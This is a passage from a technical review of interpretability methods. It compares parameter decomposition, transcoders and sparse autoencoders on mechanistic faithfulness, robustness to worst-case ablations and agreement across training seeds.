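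Because of the formula for the score, a strong query reading has no effect unless some earlier position has a strong reading from a matching key subcomponent. Query subcomponent 308 mainly matches two key subcomponents. One reads "it", and the other reads "there", "here" and, less strongly, "it". Both query-key pairs act mostly through head 3 and less through head 5.

The mechanism is rather crude. The researchers found cases where a verb late in a passage attended to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. These errors are useful evidence because an explanation invented to fit the grammar would probably not include them.

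### Closing a bracket

To follow a computation through the whole model, Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs whose nodes are subcomponents. The weight of an edge is the product of the source's reading, the source's importance, and the gradient of the target's reading with respect to the source's reading. They block the gradient from passing through any other subcomponent, so each edge measures only the source's direct effect on the target.

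One graph concerns the text "< u , v", after which the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The graph suggests the following sequence:

- In layer 1, attention carries information about the opening bracket to the position of "v". It does this partly through the general attention to recent tokens and partly through the attention to boundaries.
- In layer 2, some of this information helps activate a more specific query, which matches keys on opening brackets and similar marks. The second layer therefore builds on the first, and more information about the bracket arrives.
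- In the MLPs of layers 2 and 3, two subcomponents turn this information into a higher score for ">".

Removing the MLP subcomponent in layer 3 from the full model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.158, and removing the one in layer 2 lowered it to 0.243. Removing both lowered it to 0.046 and shifted much of the probability to other closing marks. The model evidently still represented that something was open, but not that it was an angle bracket. Removing the attention output of layer 2 at "v" similarly lowered ">" to 0.02 and raised ")" from 0.079 to 0.279.

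The graph also led the researchers to predict that the model would close the bracket straight after "u", because none of the attention steps seemed to depend on the comma. As predicted, ">" was the most likely next token, although its probability was only 0.119.

### Fourteen subcomponents or 158

An ordinary prompt involves hundreds of subcomponents, most of which have nothing to do with predicting the bracket. To isolate the relevant ones, the researchers freeze the subcomponents and learn new importances for this one prediction. The size of the resulting set depends heavily on how they test it.

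A lenient rule masks each subcomponent by exactly its new importance, which removes any subcomponent with an importance of zero. This leaves 14 subcomponents, which predict ">" correctly on their own. A stricter rule uses random and worst-case masks, as in the original training, so the discarded subcomponents have to be removable in any combination. This rule leaves 158 subcomponents and produced the sequence above. The lenient run used a penalty twice as strong, but that probably explains little of the difference, because the strict rule with the stronger penalty still kept 162 subcomponents for the prediction after "u".

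Layer 1 shows how the lenient test can mislead. Removing that layer's attention output at "v" from the full model cuts the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model clearly relies on it. But removing the same output after switching off everything outside the 158 subcomponents leaves the probability at about 1, so the lenient test counts this part of layer 1 as unnecessary.

This is probably because switching off the rest of the model also removes whatever favours other tokens, so the right answer needs little support. On "The princess lost", for example, six subcomponents alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. Such a small set shows one way the model can produce the answer, but the full model also has to suppress other answers.

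Even the strict graph is an incomplete explanation. Its edges show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a single prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The gradients can also be misleading where a softmax is saturated, much as they could be in APD.

### Grouping the subcomponents

SPD left the grouping of subcomponents into larger components to a later step. Bushnaq and colleagues now group them according to when they are important. A component counts as active whenever any of its members is. With k components, the cost of a grouping is

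Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where sᵢ is the number of tokens on which component i is active, and rᵢ is its total rank. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to name one component out of k. The second term charges for the amount of machinery in the component, and α sets how much that matters.

Suppose there are 1,024 components, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and two rank-one pieces are each active on 100 tokens. Kept separate, they cost 2,000 + 200α. If they are always active on the same tokens, merging them reduces the cost to 1,000 + 200α. If they are never active together, merging them raises it to 2,000 + 400α. (The merger also lowers k by one, which hardly changes the result.) In between, merging pays if

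α < (p / (1 − p)) × (log₂ k / 2)

where p is the chance that one piece is active when the other is. With α = 5 and 1,024 components, p has to be above one half.

The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually choosing among the few mergers that give the lowest value of its objective function. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering that value. One of the resulting components combines a value subcomponent in layer 1 with two in layer 2, and all three respond to opening angle brackets.

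The researchers seldom used these groups, because they could usually interpret single subcomponents without them, and they didn't tune α carefully. This was reasonable for studying individual examples, but the figure of 205 is therefore a count of pieces of mechanisms rather than whole mechanisms. The number of mechanisms in use could be much smaller.

It could also be larger in places, since grouping can't separate computations that share one subcomponent. Some subcomponents seemed to serve two unrelated purposes, one when their reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

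The grouping method can also fail to group attention subcomponents that work together, because it compares importances only at the same position. In "it is", the query subcomponent is important on "is" and its matching key subcomponent on "it". They form one mechanism, but same-position comparisons provide no evidence of this.

### Larger models

The full method has so far produced complete decompositions of only two small models, this one and a two-layer model trained on children's stories, which gave cleaner graphs. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the target. But training computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so training the importance network alone would have taken about twice as much computation as training the target. Bushnaq and colleagues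 expect larger targets to need larger importance networks and probably more steps of gradient ascent.

The method also shows signs of working less well in larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three pretrained models. In its intruder test, a language model is given four passages that activate one component and a fifth taken from another, and has to pick out the fifth. Guessing gives a score of 0.20.

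| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with a local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The proposed explanation is that VPD learns only from the model's final output, so the training signal for a matrix has to pass through all the later layers. The local loss in the second row, which also compares the matrix's own output with the original, helped slightly, but scores in the two larger models stayed close to chance. Removing VPD subcomponents to change a chosen feature was no more precise than removing random ones.

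These results are a serious reason to doubt that VPD works at larger scales, but they don't settle the matter. The researchers who ran the test were proposing a rival method. VPD is also sensitive to several settings, and the researchers trained it on 2 billion tokens and one matrix at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, the tokens that activated different VPD subcomponents overlapped heavily, which suggests that training had failed to find a sparse division at all. But in the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD did about as well as transcoders on a similar test.

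The rival method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), combines the second and third views. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, and each latent switches one rank-one piece of a weight matrix on or off. It trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. ASPD has already scaled further in one respect, by jointly decomposing all 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 Small into 442,368 pieces.

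ASPD's advantage on the intruder test comes partly from its design, because each piece is active exactly when its latent is, and such latents are often easy to interpret. Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require its pieces to add up to the original weights, or its inactive pieces to be removable in any combination. Adding those requirements to a closely related method generally made its results worse. ASPD may therefore be the more practical way to find interpretable pieces in a large model, but it provides weaker evidence that the model's own computation divides the same way.

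## Does the factorisation describe the computation the network performs?

Two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods. In the same way, a factorisation can reproduce a network's output while describing some other computation, even if every part is easy to interpret. A factorisation is mechanistically faithful if it describes the computation that the network really performs. Researchers can demand three levels of evidence for this, each stricter than the one before:

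1. Output matching: the active parts give nearly the same output as the network. They may belong to a substitute model, such as a transcoder.
2. Joint removal: the parts are pieces of the network itself, and removing all the inactive ones at once leaves its output nearly unchanged.
3. Free removal: the output also stays nearly unchanged if one removes any selection of the inactive parts, each of them wholly or partly.

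To state free removal exactly, multiply each part Pᵢ by a mask mᵢ. The mask is 1 for every part in S(x), the set of active parts, and can be anything from 0 to 1 for the others. Then, for every choice of masks,

f(x; m₁P₁ + … + mₙPₙ) ≈ f(x; θ)

Joint removal checks only one choice of masks, with every inactive part's mask set to 0. With 100 inactive parts, there are about 10³⁰ choices even if every mask is either 0 or 1, which is too many to check. Bushnaq and colleagues designed stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) around this condition and tested it by sampling masks at random.

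### A lookup table that explains nothing

Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to show why the weaker demands aren't enough. For every training input, they invent a part whose weights happen to give the right output on that input, and mark it as active only there. They then add one leftover part, equal to the network's weights minus all the invented parts, and mark it as never active. The parts add up to the network's weights, and on each training input the single active part gives the right output with all the others removed.

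A network with two weights, (1, 1), adds its two inputs, so it outputs 3 on both (2, 1) and (1, 2).

| Part | Weights | Active on |
|---|---|---|
| Invented part A | (1.5, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Invented part B | (3, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Leftover | (−3.5, 1) | nothing |

Part A alone gives 3 on (2, 1), and part B alone gives 3 on (1, 2). Both ignore the second input, which the network uses. They also fail on new inputs such as (0, 5), where the network outputs 5 but A and B both output 0. Anyone could construct these parts from a list of the network's outputs, without looking at its weights.

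If inactive parts can be removed freely, keeping part B should not change the output on (2, 1), where B is supposedly inactive. But keeping both A and B changes the weights to (4.5, 0) and the output to 9.

Joint removal also allows us to call two parts inactive when their effects cancel. For example, if one part raises a token's score by 4 and another lowers it by 4, removing both leaves the score unchanged. Under free removal, both count as active, because removing only one changes the score. Free removal gives the better answer, since on another input only one of the two effects may occur.

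### Combining explanations of single inputs

Free removal also lets us combine explanations. Suppose the parts in S₁ explain the output on x₁, and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂. If we run the network with only the parts in S₁ or S₂, its output stays nearly the same on both inputs. On x₁, the extra parts from S₂ are inactive, and free removal allows us to keep them while removing every part outside the two sets. The same argument applies to x₂.

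By repeating this, one could build up from single prompts to an account of how the model closes brackets, and eventually of the whole model. The lookup table doesn't allow this, because combining A and B gives 9 on one input and 4.5 on the other, when both should be 3.

In practice each step is approximate, and the errors might add up. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a decomposition has to be for explanations of single inputs to combine into a description of the whole model, or whether theirs is robust enough.

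### Small circuits of neurons

In a ReLU network, neurons meet the strictest demand exactly if every firing neuron counts as active, because a silent neuron outputs zero and keeping any fraction of zero makes no difference. But much of the first view's appeal comes from circuits far smaller than the set of firing neurons. Researchers find such circuits using a version of joint removal. They discard neurons that do fire, usually by fixing them all at their average values, and check that the rest still do the task.

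Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested how far one can trust this procedure. Drori trained weight-sparse transformers like those of Gao and colleagues on simple stories, and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense models. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then ran the same pruning method on a nonsense task, which was to continue an opening such as "when Rita went home," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The normal task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

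Circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. One attention head attended mostly to the name in the full model, but evenly to all the words in the pruned circuit. Even attention worked only because the circuit's remaining nodes carried almost no information about anything except names. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

Some circuits also made wrong predictions about new inputs. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned using only prompts in which one name was male and the other female. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name or the one that didn't match the second. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 even when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. But many of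 the 77 pruning runs that reached a low enough loss produced circuits that scored close to zero on those prompts. The runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data.

These results are a problem for the pruning method, but not necessarily for weight-sparse models. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to average values. Drori now thinks averages might have been more faithful, though the circuits for matching a pronoun would then have had around 100 nodes. Weight-based methods avoid this choice because they remove weights and let the network compute the resulting activations.

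A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen similar failures when pruning graphs of weight components. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can find a set to remove whose effects cancel in just the way needed to give the right answer. The commenter suspected that recent circuits of neurons have the same problem, but hadn't checked. Arora and colleagues rank neurons by estimated effect instead of searching directly for the best-scoring set, so their circuits are probably less prone to this problem than Drori's. But we can't be sure without testing them under free removal. Bushnaq and colleagues say that their experience with worst-case ablations "casts some doubt" on the subnetworks that most other methods find.

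### Transcoders that compute by other means

A transcoder's inactive latents output exactly zero, so removing them changes nothing, whether or not the transcoder works like the original layer. To find out whether it does, we need some way to compare the two computations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs supports only conclusions that behaviour alone can establish.

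In a preliminary study at Anthropic, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed how a transcoder can get the right answers in the wrong way. The network to be explained computes the absolute value of each of its inputs with two neurons:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that adds

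p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are learned numbers. This latent recognises p and produces the right answer for it. The original network has nothing of the kind and treats p like any other input. The transcoder gains from memorising p because of the sparsity penalty, since it can now use one latent on p instead of three. In Olah's tests, whether such latents appeared depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty.

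For example, when λ = 1 and b = 2, the latent correctly outputs 1 for each of the first three numbers on p. If we lower the first input to 0.9, the network outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because it makes each output depend on all three inputs.

The Jacobian, the matrix of responses to small changes, reveals this. For the first three inputs, the network's Jacobian at p has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the latent's has ones everywhere. Olah therefore proposed adding a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians. Computing them in full would cost too much, so the method compares their effects on a random vector v:

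‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

On average, this is proportional to the squared difference between the full matrices. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising latent, but some other latents still pointed in slightly wrong directions.

Using this remedy more widely raises two problems. First, a transcoder can match the Jacobian spuriously, through latents with large weights and very negative biases that affect the Jacobian while barely activating. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable. If a network in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large piece for the active feature and nine small ones for inactive features. A good transcoder should leave out the small pieces.

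This makes the Jacobian similarity of about 0.3 for a transcoder of Gemma 3 4B hard to judge, because even a faithful transcoder might score well below 1. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in the model's late layers, keeping only the most active neurons gave at least as good a match. There is therefore little reason to prefer the transcoder as an account of what those layers compute, at least for small changes in their input.

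### Skipping a step

One might hope that matching every layer, and not only the final output, would force a transcoder to follow the network's steps. This does limit how far the two can diverge, but a cross-layer transcoder has a way around it. The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this with a network whose weights its authors set by hand. The network computes

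(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ. For example, ReLU(a − b − 1) is 1 when a is 1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. A neuron in the second layer adds up these four results, subtracts 1, and applies a ReLU, so it fires only when both pairs differ.

The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it used no latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table, and four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true. They wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. Cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer in the original network, so the transcoder misses a step the network depends on.

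The training loss encourages this. Once a latent is active in the first layer, having it write to later layers adds little to the loss, whereas each active latent in the second layer adds to the sparsity penalty. The post reports signs of the same tendency in GPT-2 Small, where a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers of active latents in every layer. This is only indirect evidence, because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2.

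A commenter on the post cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the network on values other than 1 and −1. The reply was that two methods of multiplication can agree on every possible input and still be different algorithms. Which standard is right probably depends on the purpose. The commenter's standard is enough for predicting a model's behaviour, but not for finding out whether the model works out an answer in steps or looks it up, which is one of the post's main intended uses for these tools.

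The best way to defend transcoders is to intervene on the original model. In one experiment, researchers changed some of a transcoder's latents and the original model then answered "Sacramento", as they had expected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats this kind of check as partly independent, since a transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a similar success for addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6% when they removed the contributions of latents that copy known arithmetic neurons. Other latents that wrote to the same directions had no strong effect. So the second view can identify real mechanisms, but each mechanism has to be tested separately.

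### Changing what the layers receive

A faithful copy of a layer should work whether it receives the original model's activations or slightly faulty ones from copies of earlier layers. Bushnaq and colleagues compared adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) with transcoders on this criterion by replacing all four MLP layers of their 67-million-parameter model and measuring the rise in cross-entropy loss. For this test, they trained the transcoders to match the model's final output, as VPD does.

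| Method | Original activations as input | Faulty activations as input |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on faulty activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders did well only in the setting they were trained in. Those trained on faulty activations had apparently learned to compensate for errors in the earlier copies, which the original layers do not do. VPD was stable but never the most accurate. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the loss in accuracy as an expected consequence of faithfulness.

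The comparison somewhat favours VPD, because its training masks random selections of matrices and so covers both settings. Most transcoders are also trained to match each layer's activations, not the final output, so these results may not apply to them. The transcoders trained one layer at a time were the least brittle, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when replacing a single layer and by 0.56 to 0.99 when replacing all four.

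### How much of the model VPD recovers

Of these methods, only VPD is trained directly for free removal, so it should do relatively well on it. The next table shows the decomposed model's loss under several kinds of mask. All decomposed versions leave out Δ, the small remainder that the subcomponents don't account for.

| What runs | Cross-entropy loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
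| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Pretraining compute recovered is the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the decomposed model's loss. With an importance cut-off of 0.5, for example, the decomposed model has the same loss as the original had after 8% of its training. Models improve slowly late in training, so a small rise in loss can lower this measure a lot. Leaving out Δ alone raises the loss by about 0.01 and lowers the compute recovered by nearly 18%.

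The row for all subcomponents shows that they add up to nearly the model's weights, but it involves no sparsity. The last four rows test joint removal. They show that the subcomponents VPD selects account for much of the model's performance, but that the discarded ones together also contribute something. Random masks test free removal, and they give a lower loss because a subcomponent with zero importance still keeps half its strength on average.

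Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures with the sparse autoencoder (SAE) for GPT-4, which had 16 million latents and recovered about 10% of the pretraining compute. The SAE replaced a single layer, while VPD divided all the attention and MLP matrices in its model and recovered 8% to 27%. At first sight VPD looks much better, but the comparison is loose for several reasons:

- The 27% comes from random masks, which leave the inactive subcomponents partly on. An SAE runs only its active latents, so the fairer range for VPD is 8% to 12%.
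- The measure depends on how quickly a model was still improving at the end of training. The small model saw about 780 tokens per parameter, so a small rise in loss wipes out a large share of its compute. The same rise might cost GPT-4 a smaller share.
- GPT-4 is vastly larger, and nobody knows what VPD would recover from it.

The figures suggest that VPD's losses in accuracy are not unusual for a sparse description, but they don't show that VPD would beat an SAE on the same model.

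### Searching for the worst masks

Random masks are an easy test of free removal, because the effects of many small changes tend to cancel. For a harder test, Bushnaq and colleagues used gradient ascent on a batch of 128 texts to search for the most damaging masks. The search could turn down each subcomponent only to the extent that VPD had marked it as unimportant, and had to use one setting per subcomponent for the whole batch.

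| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8. After 20 steps, the damage to the masked model is moderate, and its text is not complete nonsense. After 160 steps, it is far worse than the uniform model because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens.

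So VPD satisfies free removal for typical masks but not for the worst ones. Training also used worst-case masks, but adjusted them for only three steps per batch. Taken literally, free removal must hold for every choice of masks, so some of the subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant do matter in certain combinations.

### How much robustness to require

A good factorisation may still fail after enough steps. In the packed networks of Bushnaq and Mendel, the noise from idle circuits mostly cancels out, but the worst masks prevent this. Suppose there are 10,000 idle circuits, each contributing either 0.001 or −0.001 at random. Their sum is typically about 0.1, but a mask that keeps the positive contributions and removes the negative ones produces a sum of about 5, fifty times as much.

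The division into circuits is correct for this network because its designers built it that way. Requiring full robustness would still reject the division, or mark thousands of idle circuits as active. Real transformers may contain a lot of this noise. In a research note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, removing the least effective 70% of a model's virtual weights raised its loss by only 0.01. Virtual weights are the connection strengths implied by what one feature writes and another reads. The result shows that many connections hardly matter when removed together, but not that removing the worst possible subset of them would be harmless.

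Free removal can also be too strict because VPD masks rank-one subcomponents separately and groups them into larger components only afterwards. If two subcomponents form one mechanism, we only need to be able to turn them down together. But VPD also requires that we can turn down either one without the other, which may force it to mark both as important on inputs that don't need them.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a practical standard, under which a decomposition should survive the ablations that people are likely to perform. If someone removes the parts of a model that matter only for biology, its behaviour on other subjects should stay the same. The choice of parts doesn't depend on the noise on, say, a recipe, so it is very unlikely to be the one combination that ruins the model's output there. Even if it were, the damage would probably be confined to a few texts. A systematic flaw is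 more worrying because an ordinary edit could trigger it on many inputs, so the researchers make the search use the same masks across a whole batch.

They accept that the idle circuits are slightly involved in the computation, so a description without them is "*mostly* mechanistically faithful". That seems reasonable for ordinary editing, where a much shorter description is worth a few rare errors. It is less reassuring for anyone who needs guarantees about rare inputs, and this standard does not specify how many search steps a decomposition should withstand.

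The failure after 320 steps is unlikely to be noise on a single input, because the masks had to do damage across 128 texts at once. But the search could adjust tens of thousands of settings, so it may have exploited peculiarities of that batch. Trying the same masks on new texts would help to show whether it did. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much greater robustness is achievable, and they want better search methods for training and for finding the remaining flaws.

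## Do the methods find one answer or many?

Many different factorisations of a network could pass every test of faithfulness. If the network has real parts, a sound method should find the same ones when a researcher changes something unrelated to the network, such as the random seed (which sets the starting values for training), the size of the dictionary, or a detail of the objective. If the parts change, at least some of them come from the method.

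Disagreement between runs is stronger evidence against a decomposition than agreement is for it. Singular value decomposition, for example, splits a matrix into the same pieces every time unless some singular values are equal, but each piece may mix several features.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting makes the parts depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger SAE had three latents instead, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

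Splitting can do harm as well as add detail, because the sparsity penalty can favour latents that combine unrelated things. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each as a direction of length one at right angles to the others. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active. For a blue square, the L1 penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2 with six latents and to √2, or about 1.41, with nine. A large enough dictionary will therefore tend to learn a "blue square" latent, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

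In absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a dictionary with one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The "lion" latent can include the direction for an initial L, so the general latent can stay off for that word, and anyone using it to find words that start with L would miss "lion".

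More training text doesn't reliably help. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than SAEs trained on 500 million.

### Whether latents are canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness by stitching together SAEs of different sizes, all trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE lacked information that the latent carries. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched SAE counts it twice.

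A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 1,536 latents captured features that an SAE half its size missed. For 657 of its latents, the best match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7, and adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error. One of them responds to "make sure". On inputs where it fires, the smaller SAE's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

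A "meta-SAE" is a second SAE trained on the directions of a large SAE's latents, to test whether those latents are atomic. One with 2,304 meta-latents, trained on the directions of 49,152 latents, used about four meta-latents for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the size of the meta-SAE, which supports the idea that the latents of large SAEs combine those of small ones.

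However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest of the Einstein direction could be something specific to Einstein, so the experiment doesn't show that the meta-latents are the true atoms. But the experiment does make it unlikely that any one dictionary size is exactly right, because larger dictionaries are more complete but seem less atomic. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

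### How much two seeds have in common

Changing the seed is a cleaner test, since the size and objective stay the same. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so they paired the latents of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes the total similarity. They did this once using the directions that latents read and once using the directions they write. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

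The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

The unshared latents were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for how well it predicted where the latent fired. Yet the latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10. So a good description gives little assurance that another run would find the same latent.

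Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar write direction. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. This test is easier than the one Paulo and Belrose used because it ignores the read directions. The dictionaries were also half the size.

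The results also depended on the type of SAE.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type explained the least variance, so stability alone is a poor reason to prefer a method. Stability does seem to reflect something about the network, though, because few latents were stable when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well.

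The unstable latents also mattered less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and many responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The unstable latents from different runs lay in nearly the same lower-dimensional space, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They let 80 features point in any direction and confined another 20 to a plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Each run had found the plane but divided it up differently. With real data, latents may be unstable for other reasons too.

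### Whether more training would bring agreement

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately long before its latents stabilize. In Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues found that after 5 million training tokens, only 2% of an SAE's latents closely matched those of an SAE trained on 500 million. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. The reconstructions were already close to those of the SAE trained on 500 million.

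They also prove that runs on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents under four conditions:

- The runs use the same objective.
- Each has enough data to estimate that objective accurately.
- Training reaches the best solution.
- Every best solution contains the same latents, apart from their order.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to local optima, where training gets stuck in a solution that small changes can't improve. That is a failure of the third condition, and better training might fix it. The plane experiment suggests a failure of the fourth condition. If several dictionaries are equally good, no amount of data or training will single one out. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, which suggests that longer training alone isn't enough.

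### Why weights are harder to split

Unlike dictionaries, methods that divide the weights require parts that add up to the original weights and can be removed freely. Braun and colleagues use the first requirement to argue that a linear map on a d-dimensional space should remain a single part of rank d because, as with a rotation, splitting it has no benefit.

The identity map in a plane shows what splitting would cost. Suppose that every input lies along one of the two axes or one of the two diagonals. For each of these four directions, take the rank-one piece vvᵀ, where v has length one. This piece copies whatever part of the input lies along v, so any input needs only one of the four. But together they are too large:

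v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + v₃v₃ᵀ + v₄v₄ᵀ = 2I

The pieces add up to I only if each is scaled to half its size. For the input (1,0), the piece along its own direction then contributes (0.5, 0), and the two diagonal pieces supply the rest. This takes three active pieces, whereas a division into the two axes never needs more than two. In general, n evenly spread pieces in d dimensions have to be scaled to d/n of their full size.

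One could get around the first restriction, much as in the lookup-table counterexample, by keeping the four pieces at full size, adding a leftover part equal to −I, and marking the leftover as inactive. The sum is then correct, and each input needs one piece. The second restriction rules this out, because removing only the leftover doubles the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD resists splitting in practice. They ran it on their 67-million-parameter model with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of the main run. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were alive, meaning active at least once per million tokens. (The earlier count of 9,972 used a different criterion.) Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same, so VPD left the extra capacity unused. Transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 latents, by contrast, used nearly all of them. The researchers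 found that weight-based methods left extra capacity unused in every model they had decomposed, all of them small.

A second comparison seems to favour VPD even more, but it is weaker evidence than the stable count. Among the live latents of the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% had at least two matches in the larger one, which is a sign of splitting. For the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7%. However, a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and VPD subcomponents often have no match that close in another run. The stable count shows that the number of parts stays the same, but the parts themselves may differ.

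### Different seeds in weight space

To compare seeds, Bushnaq and colleagues found each part's closest match in another run and averaged the cosine similarities.

| What they compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained to match each layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained to match each layer | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
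| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents after grouping | 0.32 |
| VPD subcomponents before training, as whole matrices | 0.01 |

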